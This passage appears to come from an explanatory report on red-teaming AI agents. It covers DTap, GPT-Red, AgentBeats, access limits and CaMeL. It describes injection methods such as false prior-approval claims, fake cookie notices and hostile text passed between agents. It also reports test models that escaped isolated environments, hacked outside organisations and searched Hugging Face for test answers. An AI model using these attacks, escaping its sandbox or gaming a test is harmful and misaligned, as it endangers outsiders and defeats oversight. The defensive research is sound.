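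Building DTap and its benchmark took a team of 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in fees for using AI models. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, 2,806 of them harmless, so each task took an average of about 2.4 hours of work and $18 in fees. Few companies could afford to build something similar for one agent, but they can reuse DTap's environments because it is open source.

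DTap also shows why a quick check with obvious requests is a poor way to rule out a risk. Almost all the agents refused when the researchers directly told them to carry out the malicious goals. But attacks developed for such goals and hidden in outside content or tools succeeded 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, depending on the agent. These rates are not estimates of everyday risk, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked against another agent.

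A simulation will miss some things about the live system, such as a change that the calendar tool's maker made last week. A sensible compromise is to develop attacks in simulation and then try a few on the live system, with the consent of everyone who could be affected.

### What automation adds

OpenAI followed a similar sequence when it tested an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to attack other models, practised on a close simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

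OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model of the same name, built to find weaknesses before release and to produce attacks for use in training. Human red teams are too slow to do either on the scale OpenAI wants. GPT‑Red trained against a group of defending models. It earned a reward when it caused a failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and completed their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find new attacks.

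OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in its own copy of the scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. One successful attempt was enough for a scenario to count, so these figures depend partly on how many attempts each side made. The gap is still large, and GPT-Red was not trained on these scenarios.

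OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it works against others. Other attackers still had some success against Sol in Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several turns and limited at attacks that use images. OpenAI still uses human and outside red teams alongside it, and keeps it for internal use, so other companies cannot run it on their agents. When DeepKeep tested Milliman's travel assistant, an automated attacker ran large numbers of tests and researchers handled the harder conversations by hand, a division of work that suits limits like GPT-Red's.

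Automation also leaves the choice of tests to people. For every scenario, someone had to specify what GPT-Red could control and what would count as a successful attack. For example, someone had to think of cancelling another customer's order before anyone could set it as a goal for GPT-Red.

### Does every domain need its own tests?

A company with separate agents for expenses, purchasing and customer service could save a lot of work if one set of attacks tested them all. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, from the cloud-computing company Lambda, gives some evidence that this is possible. Lambda ran a competition called AgentBeats Security Arena with the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty-two teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all using the same small open model. The final round had 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen, and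 the organisers analysed 1,433 winning attacks from it.

They sorted the attacks into ten patterns by how the text tried to persuade the defender. Four patterns each worked in several scenarios, and together they accounted for 664 of the winning attacks (46%) and 14 of the 21 scenarios. For example, a false claim of prior approval worked against both an agent that approved expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. Each of the other six was concentrated in a single scenario.

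A team that prepared attacks for particular types of scenario fell at least 13 places between the public round and the final, while a team with a general approach rose at least 13. Two teams are little evidence, but their results fit the idea that general attacks are useful against unfamiliar agents.

The 46% is a share of winning attacks, not of the agents' weaknesses, so it depends on what the teams chose to try. Attackers tend to reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks, four of which each came from a single participant. The model in AgentBeats was also small, although Lambda reports that the same patterns dominated in an early trial with leading models.

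DTap gives reasons to keep testing each domain separately. The table compares two agents on the same attacks in five of DTap's domains. In every attack, the user was innocent and a third party supplied the hostile content.

| Domain | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Google's agent framework with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0% | 16.2% |
| Finance | 7.1% | 60.0% |
| Travel | 11.7% | 84.2% |
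| Medical | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Code | 56.0% | 77.9% |

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* concludes that agents are generally more resistant to attacks in finance and travel booking than in communication. That holds for Claude Code, but travel was the worst of all 14 domains for the agent using Gemini. In travel, attacks on the Gemini agent succeeded seven times as often as attacks on Claude Code, but a travel company that looked only at the medical results would have thought the two agents about equally safe.

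The harm can also be specific to a domain. In one of Milliman's tests of its travel assistant, a hotel owner added to their hotel's record a false official notice that rival hotels had lost their licences. The assistant repeated this to the next customer who asked for a room. A false official notice would work in many domains, but only a tester who knows which hotels are really open would recognise that this answer is wrong.

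The best approach is probably to share attack patterns across agents but set goals and checks for each agent separately. A company could run one library of general attacks against all its agents and spend the time saved testing the worst harms in each domain. Variety in the library matters more than size. In AgentBeats, three different patterns worked against one email-sorting agent, so a thousand more attempts with one pattern would have left the other two untested. Small changes in wording also matter, since about 9% of the winning attacks had an almost identical version that failed.

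### Checking the test environment

A test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so the models had instructions to attack something, and the companies had turned off some usual safeguards.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents affecting three organisations. One was the accident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. In all three, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In OpenAI's case, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment that was supposed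 to be isolated. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers, according to OpenAI (2026).

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but revised that view after finding a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Telling a model that it is in a simulation therefore does not replace isolating it.

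An office assistant is much less likely to break into another company, but it could still email a real customer if the imitation mail system were connected by mistake. Before the first run, testers should check every route out of the environment, including connections they left open on purpose. They should also tell the agent which systems it may touch and watch the logs during the test, so they can stop the test if anything leaves the environment. An environment built by another company needs the same checks, because an outside partner built the one in which Anthropic's incidents occurred.

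## Does limiting an agent's access reduce what must be tested?

Limiting an agent's access reduces what a red team must test, but the team must then test the limits too. The office assistant described earlier has 15 combinations of entry point and response. Without the ability to send mail, it would have ten. Without the calendar tool, it would have four, because three of its five entry points and one of its three responses depend on that tool.

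The table applies five measures to the assistant.

| Measure | Tests the red team may drop | Tests it still needs | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar key that can only add meetings | Attacks that aim to delete meetings | Whether the calendar service refuses a deletion; false meetings | The employee deletes meetings herself |
| Mail to trusted recipients only | Most attacks that email files to strangers | Whether the restriction holds; other ways to send data out; false answers | No mail to new contacts |
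| Approved tools at fixed versions | Attacks through any other tool | Whether the agent's software refuses unlisted and altered tools; hostile text that approved tools return | New features and fixes arrive later |
| Approval of each outgoing message | Very few | Whether she notices a harmful message | Her time |
| A plan fixed before the agent reads any outside data | Many attacks that need an action outside the plan | False data, tool descriptions, and the software that enforces the plan | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads |

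### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends least privilege in its guidance for organisations that use agents, published in January 2026 and revised on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) favours limits outside the model, such as an access control that blocks a tool, over a prompt telling the agent not to use it. Hostile text may override a prompt, so testers would still have to try every kind of attack. If the calendar service itself rejects deletions, testers can check that by trying a few deletions directly. IMDA advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment.

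Limits on what an agent may reveal take more work to check. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company, with seven user accounts and four areas of business data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts could not open, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

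Least privilege helps less when the agent needs a dangerous permission for its ordinary work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. IMDA says current systems usually grant permissions with a fixed scope, although agents may need permissions that change with the task. The office assistant would therefore keep its permission to send mail even when it was only summarising messages, and the red team would have to test that case.

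### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but it also covers attacks that change or destroy data without sending it anywhere.

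Meta's main example is a mail assistant with all three properties. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. Keeping it away from real private data would make it nearly useless. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, testers no longer need to try many wordings of a stranger's email, but they need to check whether a stranger can pass as a trusted sender. An attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account would still get through.

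The rule applies to a single session, but an agent's memory can carry hostile text into a later one. Two sessions could each follow the rule but together break it, so testers still need to run sequences of sessions unless the developer also restricts memory.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or against false information in its answers, so a red team still has to test for both when an agent follows the rule.

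### Approved tools and fixed versions

IMDA recommends listing trusted MCP servers and blocking all others. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, was stricter at first: in October 2025 it gave its staff two coding assistants with no access to MCP servers and kept the assistants away from critical systems. A second phase gradually adds approved servers, starting with the one for Figma, a design program. GovTech also red-teamed the controls it built for this phase.

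An approved list controls which tools the agent can use, but not who wrote the text those tools return. GitHub's own MCP server would be an obvious choice for such a list, yet it could give an agent a bug report written by an attacker. Testers can ignore unlisted tools once they have confirmed that the agent can't use them, but they need to test approved tools as thoroughly as before.

Approval also has to apply to a particular version of a tool. IMDA advises organisations to review a tool again when it is modified, but they can do so only if they know about the change. Pinning a tool to one version can prevent unnoticed changes to software the company installs, but only if the agent checks what it receives. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not make that check.

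Lists of approved commands can be too broad. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command, such as one that fetches documentation. A later command might match the approved type but do something riskier, so CodeBuddy asks for approval again when a command looks suspicious. Testers should therefore try harmful actions that closely resemble approved ones.

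### Human approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It gives the example of Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent needs no engineer. For 30%, an engineer must approve its proposed fix, and the agent does not act on the riskiest 10%.

Human approval provides little protection if people approve requests by habit. Meta says a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change requests and how long they take, since few rejections and fast responses may mean reviewers have stopped paying attention. Neither document estimates how often reviewers miss a harmful request.

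A reviewer's rejection rate is a poor measure of how well they catch harmful requests when those requests are rare. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.5% of them all, which is almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything. A red team can learn more by adding known harmful requests to a simulated queue. If the reviewer misses 6 out of 20, an attack that gets the agent to propose a harmful action 10% of the time would succeed about 3% of the time.

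The simulated queue should be as long and repetitive as the real one, because a reviewer who reads the first request carefully may barely read the fiftieth. The test should also use the real approval window, since Cursor's window hid the stolen keys from the user. Asking for approval less often may help. GovTech lets its developers run some commands in a sandbox without approval so they have fewer decisions to make, but the sandbox then needs testing too.

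### CaMeL

CaMeL is a design that lets an agent use untrusted data without letting the data choose its actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It has three parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call. It never sees what the tools return.
- A second model reads the untrusted data and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It cannot call tools.
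- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy.

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. The program has one step that sends email. A hostile line in the notes could distort the summary but could not add a second email.

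*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. This includes tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover tool poisoning. A company that gives a CaMeL agent third-party tools still has to test their descriptions.

#### Results with and without CaMeL

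Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which one agent passes work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL in every agent, and left CaMeL's optional security policies off.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | User tasks completed without CaMeL | User tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
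| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but GPT-4.1 completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. The stronger models lost less. Excluding harmless tasks that it refused, Fable 5's completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%. For GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced usefulness by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks in this test, because none had succeeded without it. It would help such a model only against stronger attacks than AgentDojo's.

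Most of the lost tasks required the agent to change its plan after reading something. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths the planning model anticipated.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its security policies are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, it completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With them on, it completed 37.5% with each model, and none of 588 attacks succeeded. The attack counts exclude runs that did not finish.

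#### Which tests can a red team drop?

Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 banking cases by what the attack needed. In 97, the attack needed a tool call that should never appear in a program written for the user's task, such as a payment when the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. CaMeL's basic design generally resists these attacks without any policies, so a red team could give these cases, about two-thirds of the total, low priority.

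It could not safely drop all 97 of these cases, because they included two of the five successful attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, so whoever wrote the file again controlled which tool the agent used.

All four successful attacks on a similar design in *SPA* (2026) occurred on the same banking task. Restricting how untrusted data could be used stopped those four attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Vague requests are a problem for other defences too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine what it did. Testers of a limited agent should therefore spend more of their time on requests like "deal with this email".

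#### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL cannot check whether data is true. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file and an attacker has replaced the bill, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still pay the attacker. According to Garby and colleagues, this attack is outside CaMeL's stated scope.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted hostile text in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents kept to their plans. The third received the summary as part of its instructions, so it treated the hostile text as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in the table worked this way, and testing each agent alone would have missed them. The researchers stopped these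 attacks by sending data between agents separately from instructions, but this reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate further, from 73% to 66%.

Computer use is harder still, because the planning model must anticipate what will be on the screen without seeing it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CaMeL on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, and each branch is a choice that hostile content might influence. In one attack, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led the agent to the attacker's site. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the attacker did not have to add an action.

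### Should limits come before testing?

One argument for limiting an agent's access first is that no number of failed attacks proves the agent secure. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that defences against prompt injection are not a robust boundary and recommends enforcing rules outside the model.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They tested ten defences with attacks adapted to each one. PIGuard, a classifier for detecting prompt injections, had stopped every attack from a fixed list on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against the adaptive ones.

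The opposing argument is that limits are software too and can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found several bugs in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, untrusted data could lose its label when the program inserted it into a longer text. The code that reran failed programs was also outside the tracked part of the system, so repeated failures could gradually reveal a secret.

In response, they built an agent on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that it tracks data correctly. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL did without its policies. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models, and both replaced the payment instructions in a file that the user had told the agent to follow. A proof can rule out mistakes in how software enforces a policy, but people still have to decide which files an agent may take payment instructions from.

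Limits on an agent's access should probably be set before testing, because a red team wastes its time attacking access that the agent will not have once deployed. But the red team should know what each limit is supposed to prevent and try to get around the limit. IMDA recommends both limits and tests, and warns that some risk will always remain.
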